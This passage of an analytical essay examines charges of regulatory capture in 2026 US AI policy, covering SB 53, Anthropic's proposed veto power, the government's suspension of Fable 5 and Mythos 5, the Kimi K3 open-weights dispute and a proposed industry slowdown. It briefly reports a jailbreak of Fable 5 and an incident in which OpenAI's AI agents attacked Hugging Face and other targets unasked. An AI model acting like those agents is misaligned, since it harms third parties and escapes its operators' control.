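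Donations are better evidence of what the donors want. Andreessen had once cast the heads of the large AI companies as bootleggers, but by 2026 he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were the main funders of one campaign against state AI rules, and Meta was funding another. The Brockmans gave their own money, so their gifts don't formally represent OpenAI's position, and OpenAI said after SB 53 passed that it could "live with it". Still, if laws like SB 53 gave the leading companies valuable protection from start-ups, it would be odd for OpenAI's president and Meta to spend so much fighting them.

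SB 53 may give Anthropic an advantage over its large rivals. As with SB 1047, Anthropic already had the kind of safety plan the law requires, so complying costs it little, and rivals can no longer save money by doing less. That would be a mild case of raising rivals' costs, but the rivals are OpenAI, Google and Meta, so it offers little support for the claim about start-ups.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats neither side as the public's champion. It counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors across both networks, and argues that such sums drown out everyone else. It also cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. This charge of agenda capture fits the spending better than Sacks's accusation fits SB 53. Candidates who hear mainly from these donors will hear a lot about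 who should regulate frontier models and less about local data centres.

Anthropic gave Sacks's suspicion better support nine months after he voiced it. Announcing its second gift in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that governments should ultimately be able to slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. The company had backed a monitoring measure and was now asking for a centralizing one, the progression that critics of Biden's reporting rule had feared. Anthropic said models had become much more dangerous, citing the thousands of serious software flaws that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found. That may well be right, but a power to block releases can exclude a competitor in a way that SB 53 cannot.

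## Government power to block model releases, June 2026

Anthropic's July announcement repeated a request its chief executive had made a month earlier. On 10 June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked the United States to regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft, with mandatory testing and a government power to block or reverse releases. Two days later, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. By the end of the month, OpenAI was offering its newest model only to government-approved customers. Critics had expected this kind of power to protect the leading companies, but officials were using it to restrict them.

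### What Amodei proposed

Amodei wanted qualified outside testers to examine models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model only if it posed unacceptable risks in one of these areas, and the law would have to include safeguards against political favouritism.

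This went well beyond what Anthropic had backed before. The federal transparency framework it promoted in 2025, like SB 53, relied on developers publishing their safety practices and test results, so a company could publish an alarming result and release the model anyway. Amodei said that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so binding rules would probably have missed the important ones. He thought Claude Mythos Preview had removed that reason for waiting, at least for cyberattacks.

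Anthropic (2026) published a detailed plan, the Advanced AI Framework, alongside the essay. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, have access to the company's most capable models and publish a review. A government agency could act if:

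- the developer had not completed and published the required documents;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator did not get enough time or access;
- the company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could seek a fine or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on a model already in use.

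Under Anthropic's detailed plan, a developer could release a model without asking anyone, and the agency would step in only after one of the four violations. That is a veto, and it is looser than the licensing that the aircraft comparison suggests. An airline can't carry passengers in a new design until the FAA has certified it. A company under a ban, however, would need to satisfy somebody that it had fixed the problem before it could release anything new. How close the veto comes to licensing depends on whether the agency must go to court, as California's attorney general would have had to under SB 1047, or can impose the ban itself. Anthropic left that choice to legislators, and both versions are centralizing measures. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, could not block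 a release.

Anthropic also set a stricter condition for pre-emption. In 2025 Amodei had accepted that a federal transparency standard could replace state laws. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's own summary, says Congress should now override state laws only with a law at least as strong as the new plan.

### The charge that followed

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted, the day the essay came out, that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, made that accusation at length in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He compared Amodei's plan to an approval process that brand-name drug companies had designed to keep generic drugs off the market. He argued that only wealthy companies could afford the testing and that a ten-person start-up could not handle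 the compliance work. He also expected the plan to suppress open-source models and push their users towards companies like Anthropic.

The essay on its own gives Miller some support, since its testing proposal mentions only a compute threshold. But under the detailed plan, the rules would apply to a ten-person start-up only if it earned $500 million or spent $1 billion a year.

Those financial conditions matter a great deal. At the 2023 estimate of about $100 million for 10^26 operations, a run at Anthropic's threshold costs

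$100 million × (10^25 / 10^26) = $10 million.

Many start-ups can raise that much, so the financial conditions provide nearly all the protection for small developers. The plan would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year, and Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense as dangerous models get cheaper to train. If legislators adopted the testing rules without the financial conditions, Miller would be right about who pays. Lawfare notes that start-ups already dispute Amodei's claim that revenue thresholds protect them.

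The charge is stronger without the accusation about motives. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Nobody has to intend that result, because the cost of evaluators and reports is largely fixed and is therefore the greatest burden for a company that has only just crossed the threshold.

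Delay could cost developers more than the testing itself. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that a frontier model recoups much of its cost in the few months before competitors catch up. A month's wait would hurt a company with one product and impatient investors more than one whose older models still sell well. If every developer has to wait a month, though, each new model still has about as long on the market before the next one arrives. Unequal delays harm competition more, and they depend on how evaluators and officials treat each company.

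Some critics object even to audits that could not block a release. In June, Ball and Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to President Biden, asked Congress in *The New York Times* to require independent audits of developers' safety claims. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* called the proposal regulatory capture by Anthropic, sold as "bipartisan wisdom". Ball seems unlikely to have been acting for Anthropic, since he announced the same month that he was joining OpenAI, though audits might suit both companies.

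Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem* defends Amodei's motives by arguing that he has been consistent, asking for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead and continuing to ask once Anthropic led. His warnings have been consistent, but the remedy has been less so. In 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators not to let the state sue over a poor safety plan before any harm had occurred. In 2026, when investors valued the company at $965 billion, it wanted officials to be able to stop a release before any harm. New evidence about cyberattacks could explain the change, and so could Anthropic's stronger market position.

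David Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture in August, on the podcast he co-hosts. According to Fortune (2026), the investor Gavin Baker had said on the show that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker's account is second-hand, and even if the quotation is accurate, it is a forecast about AI and not evidence of a plan to use regulation against rivals.

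### The executive order and the loss of Fable 5

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June, after calling off a signing planned for 21 May. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS. The draft he rejected allowed the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The signed order allows up to 30 days.

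The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design the scheme, so nothing had to be ready before August. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then choose to give the government early access to those models, and officials help choose the trusted partners who get access next. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the scheme "voluntary in form" but noted how much government apparatus it creates.

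Under one clause, nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. The clause is narrower than a ban on licensing because it leaves the government's other legal powers intact, and officials used one of those powers ten days later.

Anthropic received an export control directive on 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on the company's own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two models have the same underlying abilities, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general use. Anthropic decided it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive, and the law firm Greenberg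 Traurig described it as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), Amazon had reportedly given the administration a report on the jailbreak. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to want the models withdrawn, but if the account is right, a private warning from one large company was enough to start the process.

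Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher who thought Anthropic had supplied the government's legal case by describing its products as dangerous. If Girnus is right, Anthropic's warnings were a poor way to protect its market position.

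Anthropic replied that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair "statutory process". The directive fell well short of the plan Anthropic had published two days before. It cited no published findings from an evaluator and needed no court approval. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, officials were also treating similar models differently. But Anthropic had offered most of its protections as options that legislators could choose and combine, and even the version that involved courts allowed temporary bans in an emergency. A government could adopt the power without the protections, which is a reason to worry about the proposal whatever Anthropic's motives were.

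Access returned in stages. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. Anthropic also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common score for jailbreak severity, and hoped this would help form "the basis for systematic rules for the whole industry".

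That hope is better evidence for the capture charge than anything in Amodei's essay, because four of the largest AI companies would write a test that officials might later apply to everyone else. But a shared score could save newcomers the expense of developing their own. The effect on smaller developers depends largely on whether they get a say in it.

### The request to OpenAI

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. OpenAI began with about 20 partners the next day. According to Quartz (2026), Altman told staff that the government was approving access one customer at a time. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) explains that, in practice, OpenAI sent names to officials,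 who gave feedback. The company called its cooperation voluntary but said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source said the government had given OpenAI a green light, and the company released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. A White House official rejected that description in a statement to Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official may have been right about the law, but OpenAI had just seen Fable 5 disappear and had good reason to treat a request as an instruction.

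| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the restriction | Export control directive | Request |
| Stage | Fable 5 already in general use | Before release |
| Who had access meanwhile | At first nobody, then over 100 US organisations for Mythos 5 | About 20 partners at first |
| Wait for general access | 19 days for Fable 5 | 13 days from the limited launch |

### Ball's alternative to improvised licensing

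Ball published *What Should Be Done* on 26 June, the day of GPT-5.6's limited launch. He had announced his move to OpenAI, which he called his "future (but still not current) employer". His argument suited OpenAI's interests that week, though he had already warned about informal licensing when Trump signed the order.

He accepted that the security concerns were serious, but objected that the administration had in practice created compulsory licensing with requirements that nobody knew, including the officials in charge. He argued that officials would refuse every request for a general release until they had a standard. That was too pessimistic, since Fable 5 returned five days later and GPT-5.6 reached the public within two weeks. But neither release followed from a published standard, so the next developer still could not know what to prepare.

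Ball wanted Congress to turn the state laws on safety frameworks into federal law and add government-licensed private auditors. The auditors would check whether each laboratory followed its own framework and how it controlled the use of AI to build better AI. They would examine the company as a whole, because thresholds based on a model's characteristics go out of date quickly and laboratories use powerful models internally before releasing them. The government could require certification, or encourage it by giving certified companies some protection from lawsuits or by buying only from them.

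This would remove officials' power to hold up a single product, but it leaves two routes to capture. First, auditors would begin by checking companies against plans the companies had written themselves. Ball argued that the leading laboratories were best placed to write good plans, but their habits could then become the standard for everyone. Second, Ball expected large corporate customers and insurers to avoid uncertified laboratories even if certification stayed optional, so a new developer might need a certificate to do business.

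### What access to officials is worth

The June restrictions count against the view that giving officials discretion over model releases reliably serves the leading companies. Officials applied the restrictions first to Anthropic and then to OpenAI, and both companies objected to how they worked. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, there is no sign that either company sought the restrictions as a barrier to rivals.

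The evidence is limited, however, because the restrictions targeted models that few companies could build. No start-up asked to release a comparable model, so nobody found out how officials would treat one. The restrictions also affected the leading companies unequally, since OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5 while Fable 5 was unavailable. Smaller companies lost out as customers, because start-ups outside the approved groups temporarily had to compete against organisations with better tools. Ball warned that narrow access tends to favour those who already have economic and political power.

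Discretion also rewards companies for knowing the right officials. If each week of delay costs a company L, and good contacts shorten the wait from w₀ weeks to w₁, those contacts are worth

L × (w₀ − w₁).

In a hypothetical example, a company that loses $100 million for each week of delay would save $400 million if its wait were cut from six weeks to two. A start-up that loses $1 million a week would save $4 million, which might not cover the cost of a Washington office. The large company can therefore afford to spend far more on persuading officials, even if the officials are honest.

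The treatment of the two companies fits this worry. OpenAI had been working with the administration on its release since before Anthropic's models went offline, and Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, on 24 June. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court and had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Ball said in the Cognitive Revolution episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that Anthropic got an order with about 90 minutes' notice. Part of the difference has an innocent explanation, since Fable 5 was already in public use and officials believed that someone had got past its safeguards. Two cases are too few to show how much the companies' relationships with the administration mattered.

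Published criteria and a right of appeal would make contacts less valuable, but small developers would still find the criteria harder to meet than large ones would. By mid-July Altman, who had called pre-release approval "disastrous" a year earlier, was proposing an American-led international body to certify AI companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded standards body whose voluntary reviews could become a condition of market access. Ball had compared AI companies to the cryptocurrency industry, which came to prefer clear rules after the Biden administration's crackdown. Altman and Hassabis may also have come to prefer clear rules, or they may have expected to help write them.

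## The July 2026 dispute over open-weight models

Officials could withdraw Fable 5 from the public in June because people used it through servers and Anthropic could cut off access. On 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Nobody could withdraw the model once other people had copies of the weights. Within days of the launch, Trump administration officials were again considering ways to keep Chinese models out of American businesses, and critics were accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting the same thing.

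### Why Kimi K3 mattered

Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, the building of the parts of a website or app that users see. It cost roughly 40% less, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers after three days because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

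Other assessments were less favorable. Moonshot itself said that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably six. After a week of use, Semafor called it "meh" because it was much worse at finding security flaws and used so many tokens that it saved less money than its lower price suggested.

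K3 could hurt its American rivals without being the best model. When a model's weights are public, any cloud company can run it, and competition between those companies holds the price close to the cost of computing. OpenAI and Anthropic can then charge extra only for what their own models do better. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that this leaves the closed developers with less profit to spend on the next model and makes investors less willing to fund them. Many companies already preferred cheaper Chinese models to more powerful American ones, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026).

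### Ball's forecast

On 17 July Dean Ball, by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, posted six observations about K3 on X. He called it a very good model and did not think distillation (training one model on another's outputs) could explain away its performance. But he argued that open-weight models deter investment in the frontier, and that a world dominated by them would probably end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public service. Lambert agreed that open-weight models deter this investment, but thought slower investment and less concentrated power would be good for society.

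The fifth observation provoked the charge of regulatory capture. Ball guessed that the administration would decide its "best strategy" was to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. Without a ban, agencies could issue informal warnings, such as a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible backdoors, and regulated companies would avoid the models. "It needn't be that well justified," he wrote. He added that officials probably wouldn't want to scare the largest cloud companies out of hosting the models, because start-ups would then turn to sketchier providers.

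Such a warning could lead banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses to drop a competitor, at almost no cost to the remaining companies, even though it would not deny anyone permission.

The entrepreneur Will Manidis thought Ball was urging America to "clear the American market of a cheaper frontier competitor". David Sacks wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition" (Dellinger 2026, *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*). Dellinger distrusted both sides, because he thought Ball was worried about OpenAI's revenue and that Sacks, who reportedly held nearly 500 stakes in companies with ties to AI, mainly wanted to stop regulation.

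Ball answered that he tries to describe reality as he sees it, even when he dislikes it. He had also called government departments' reasons for blocking Chinese AI "ill-justified", and thezvi, who defends him, says he opposed a ban. His claim to be predicting rather than recommending is credible, because the forecast had a precedent. In 2025 the National Security Agency and a White House cyber office considered an advisory discouraging American companies from using Chinese models, according to Axios reporting that Interconnects quotes. But "best strategy" reads like advice, and Ball's new employer stood to gain if anyone followed it. Either way, his post on X doesn't show that OpenAI was lobbying for such warnings.

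The only report of actual lobbying is a claim that Lawfare repeats from Axios. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Meeting records or a named official would make this strong evidence of attempted entry-barrier capture, but the source is anonymous, and "allies" could mean almost anyone.

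The claim fits poorly with Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which he wrote that the technology industry had been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition" in recent decades. He was more concerned that lawyers, health care companies, universities and the media would use a central AI regulator to hold back a technology that threatened their income. The big companies' opposition to SB 1047 fits his generalisation about the industry. In a footnote, however, he observed that large technology firms had often used existing regulatory structures to their advantage. His July scenario would work that way, because the Federal Reserve already supervises banks and nobody would need to lobby Congress for a new barrier.

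### The open letter

A week after Ball's post, 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang led the effort, but Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) says Microsoft shepherded it. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, give start-ups and researchers more access to compute, and invest in shared data sets, tools and tests. They also wanted officials to treat distillation as an ordinary technique and deal with unlawful copying through targeted rules. They admitted that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

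The letter does not directly mention China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, though it appeared four days after reports of a renewed push to ban Chinese models. Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral, Mozilla, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were among the first to sign. By 3 August the list had more than 270 names, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included EleutherAI, the open research group that Stella Biderman leads, which had criticised parts of SB 1047.

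OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but joined over the weekend, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, attributes this to bad publicity, because coverage had focused on the leading laboratories' absence. A week of accusations about Ball's post gave OpenAI another reason to sign. Signing also committed the companies to little, since a company can oppose "premature" restrictions today and support restrictions later, when it no longer considers them premature. The signatures therefore count somewhat against Sacks's claim that the closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate open models, but they don't refute it.

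Nvidia has a plain commercial interest in open models, because whoever runs them needs chips. K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so merely holding the model takes

1,400 / 80 = 17.5,

or at least 18 chips, before it has answered a single question. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, explains that Nvidia benefits indirectly whenever open models lead more people to run AI on its hardware. Nvidia had also put about $800 million into Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models and another of the first signatories.

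The letter's request for more compute for start-ups would also help Nvidia, since it would require buying more chips. Ball said that while he worked in government, self-described accelerationists had lobbied him for a federally funded data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train models at a subsidy and give them away. Stigler saw a subsidy's drawback for an established industry as the new firms it attracts, but those firms are potential customers for a supplier such as Nvidia.

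### What Anthropic said it wanted

Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that on 27 July Amodei rejected the accusation that the company was protecting its closed-model business, writing that it had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models.

Amodei's full statement, which Anthropic published, describes two main fears. The greater is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful models than America's and uses them for military superiority or repression. He considers it irrelevant whether such a government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret. His second fear is that criminals use a model for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the model itself is badly misaligned. Open weights can make this worse, because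 safeguards and monitoring are very hard to apply and a developer can't withdraw a model it has released. But Amodei argued that stopping American businesses from using open models would not help, since the people who worry him are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

He wanted three other measures: an end to US sales of powerful chips and chipmaking machines to China, a US crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with much of the letter but not with its confidence that wide access helps defenders. He feared that in biology an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop.

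Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, did not accept the denial. In his headline, he wrote that Anthropic "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". He sees distillation as a way of learning from another model's answers, much as AI companies trained their models on other people's writing, and thinks calling it theft is nonsense. He also argues that restrictions would lead the next generation of developers to build on foreign models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also finds the complaint about distillation awkward coming from an industry that has been sued over training on allegedly pirated books.

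Whether the charge of a disguised ban holds depends on the measure. Chip controls slow Chinese developers whether their models are open or closed, and do not restrict American open-weight developers. A crackdown on distillation would weaken some open models without eliminating them. Ball and Lambert both thought distillation explained little of K3's performance, and Masnick himself says that distilled models are likely to be weaker than the originals and to come out later. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) notes that, by the government's own account, the misconduct consisted of fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips. Rules against those need not restrict open weights. Mandatory testing could come much closer to a ban, and Amodei defended it in August.

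### Amodei and Baker

Gavin Baker repeated a second-hand claim that Amodei had talked of Anthropic becoming the world's only private company. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, called this completely untrue and said that Anthropic feared concentrated economic power most, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Baker thanked him for "setting the record straight", but said that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard versions of the story and found it believable because it matched Amodei's public messaging.

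Baker then said that if AI is dangerous, the choice is between letting a few companies and politicians control it because it is too dangerous to spread, and giving it to everyone because it is too dangerous to concentrate. He thought trusting people with absolute power to treat humanity well had rarely worked. Webull reports that he cited Mark Zuckerberg on the risks of concentration. He also said Amodei's campaign for regulation had failed and might increase opposition to data centres, and he wanted Amodei to speak more positively about benefits such as new medicines. Baker had a stake in the dispute because his investment firm, Atreides Management, had signed the open letter.

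Amodei replied on 15 August that this was a "false choice". He wrote that Silicon Valley treats regulation as another word for capture and so overlooks how fair institutions can spread power. He compared them to courts, which can feel stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people far better than mob justice. He said Anthropic had tried to propose rules that slowed the leaders and helped smaller competitors. SB 53 and SB 1047 exempted companies below a certain revenue or training cost, and the tests Anthropic now wanted would be stricter for frontier models than for those behind them, which he said "differentially advantages challengers".

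Amodei also argued that AI concentrates power regardless of the law, because better models need more compute. He thought open weights help a little, but mostly shift power towards the companies with the most chips. Just holding K3 takes 18 chips, which partly supports his argument. Few start-ups own that many, but they can rent them from competing cloud companies, whereas only Anthropic and its partners can offer Claude. Amodei denied that his campaign had failed. The administration was reportedly moving towards testing frontier models, and open models near the frontier, before release, which he supported. He also liked Demis Hassabis's idea of a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers.

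As for his tone, Amodei blamed the public's dislike of AI on a "crisis of trust" that began long before his warnings (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). He thought people would distrust an advertisement promising that AI will cure cancer, but that "actually curing cancer" would work. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. Sacks was unpersuaded, saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", according to Fortune, meaning something like the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues.

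Amodei's account of the exemptions is mostly right but too generous. SB 53 imposes light duties on developers below its revenue threshold, and Anthropic had sought a stricter fine-tuning threshold in SB 1047.

### When the challenger publishes its weights

Stricter tests at the frontier help challengers as long as they trail the leaders. The leaders have to pay for the hard tests and wait for the results, while a company several months behind faces lighter ones. The problem arises when an open-weight developer catches up and faces the hard tests too.

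Suppose it trains a model as capable as the best closed one, and both face the same test. Let D be the harm a model could do without safeguards, s the share of that harm its safeguards prevent, and T the most harm a regulator will accept. The closed model passes if

D × (1 − s) ≤ T.

Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, so s is effectively zero and the model passes only if D ≤ T. To use invented figures, if T is 10 and s is 80% for a closed model, that model can pass with a D of up to 50, while an open model can pass only with a D of 10 or less. Only closed developers could release models that fall between those limits. The test would apply the same rule to every developer but still prevent open developers from releasing frontier models, so Masnick's charge is much stronger here than it is for chips or distillation.

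An open model cannot be recalled, which adds to the problem by giving officials a reason to test for longer and to refuse release in doubtful cases. If officials had been wrong to let Fable 5 return, they could have asked Anthropic to switch it off again. Anthropic's June plan would allow an agency to seek limits on a model already in use, but those limits could not affect copies on other people's computers.

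The public has an interest in that caution. Forkast reported that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for American frontier models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Ball thought models at this level made the world only a bit more dangerous, and thezvi put the chance of people regretting K3's release at about 10%. An open model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview would be a harder case. Barring a developer from publishing one could protect both the public and Anthropic's profits.

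A fair test would also have to be sceptical about closed models. Someone got past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, and thieves can steal a closed model's weights. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) points out that the security incident OpenAI disclosed in July began inside the company's private research environment, before any pre-release check could have applied. If regulators assume that closed models are safe because their developers can watch them, the test will favour those developers more than the risk justifies.

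Amodei's exemptions don't settle the matter, because Anthropic has described two different ones. Its June plan covers only developers with large AI revenues or research budgets. A company that gives its models away might have neither, and could publish a frontier model untested. That exemption protects open challengers but leaves the danger Amodei describes. In July he wanted tests for every sufficiently capable model, whatever the developer's revenue. This would address the danger, but a small company that reached the frontier would lose its exemption just as it became a serious competitor.

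An American law would also not cover Moonshot, the developer that started the argument. Moonshot did not submit K3 to the White House's voluntary review, and no American agency could have stopped it from publishing in Beijing. A mandatory test would bind Reflection AI and Meta. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to it because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. He also hopes that new training methods will make open weights safer, which would raise s above zero. Until testing is global or open weights are safer, his proposal would mainly burden American open-weight developers, and some of their customers would probably switch to Chinese models.

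### What the government had done by December

The harshest options never took effect. Officials had considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which cuts foreign companies off from American technology and business unless the government grants a licence. They had also considered making American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation. Zhou reports that by mid-October the government had neither listed the Chinese laboratories over distillation nor banned commercial use of their models.

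| Measure | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at several departments | Employees' use of Chinese AI | In force by July 2026 |
| A 2026 federal law | Some uses of DeepSeek's models, with waivers | In force |
| Commerce rules on remote access | Chinese use of advanced American chips and servers from a distance | Issued in November 2026 |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Pentagon use of models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and others, and of models derived from them | Not law by 4 December 2026 |
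| China FIREWALL Act | Federal use of Chinese models and of software built on them | Introduced on 1 October 2026 |

ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes the November rules, which extend the export controls on chips but do not restrict downloaded models. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, compared Chinese models to the cheap Huawei equipment that American phone companies later had to remove. The report's recommendations included building an American alternative, finding out where Chinese models are running and penalising illicit extraction from American models.

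American AI companies may have done more than the government to hold back Chinese developers. In October Anthropic said that new defences had cut the amount of reasoning that distillers could extract from Claude by 90 to 99%. Sacks suggested that such measures might reduce the need for officials to intervene.

Some American start-ups would lose business under the two pending procurement measures, because neither applies only to the Chinese developers. A start-up that had built its product on K3 could still sell that product to a bank, but under the FIREWALL Act it would have to replace the model before selling to a federal agency.

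## The proposed coordinated slowdown and its antitrust exemption

In August 2026 Amodei defended rules that would slow the leading AI companies and help smaller ones catch up. A month later he proposed that the leaders agree among themselves to slow down, which would probably require protection from antitrust law. The licences that critics attacked in 2023 would have let officials decide who could proceed. Under the new plan, competitors would decide together how fast their products improve, and economists call companies that do that a cartel.

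### What Amodei proposed and how OpenAI responded

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators continuing access to their work. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, governments would eventually seek a global agreement that included authoritarian states. The second step caused the antitrust dispute, and Amodei acknowledged that some of it would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wanted to make sure that companies took long enough to align and safeguard each model, not to halt training.

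Two developments had persuaded Amodei to support a slowdown. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. In the incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, a swarm of its AI agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a slowdown might give researchers an extra year or two to work on alignment. The pause that campaigners requested in 2023 had made little sense to him, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

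Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant that no company would lose customers for being careful, but it also means that the leading companies would keep their lead, which matters for antitrust.

OpenAI was already moving towards a slowdown. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the Hugging Face breach led the company to pause its own training, and Altman said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. Shortly before Amodei's essay, OpenAI called for shared standards, including on "when development should slow or stop". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the essay. OpenAI representatives also told reporters that they had talked to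 Anthropic and Google about pausing development.

### Why the agreement might be illegal

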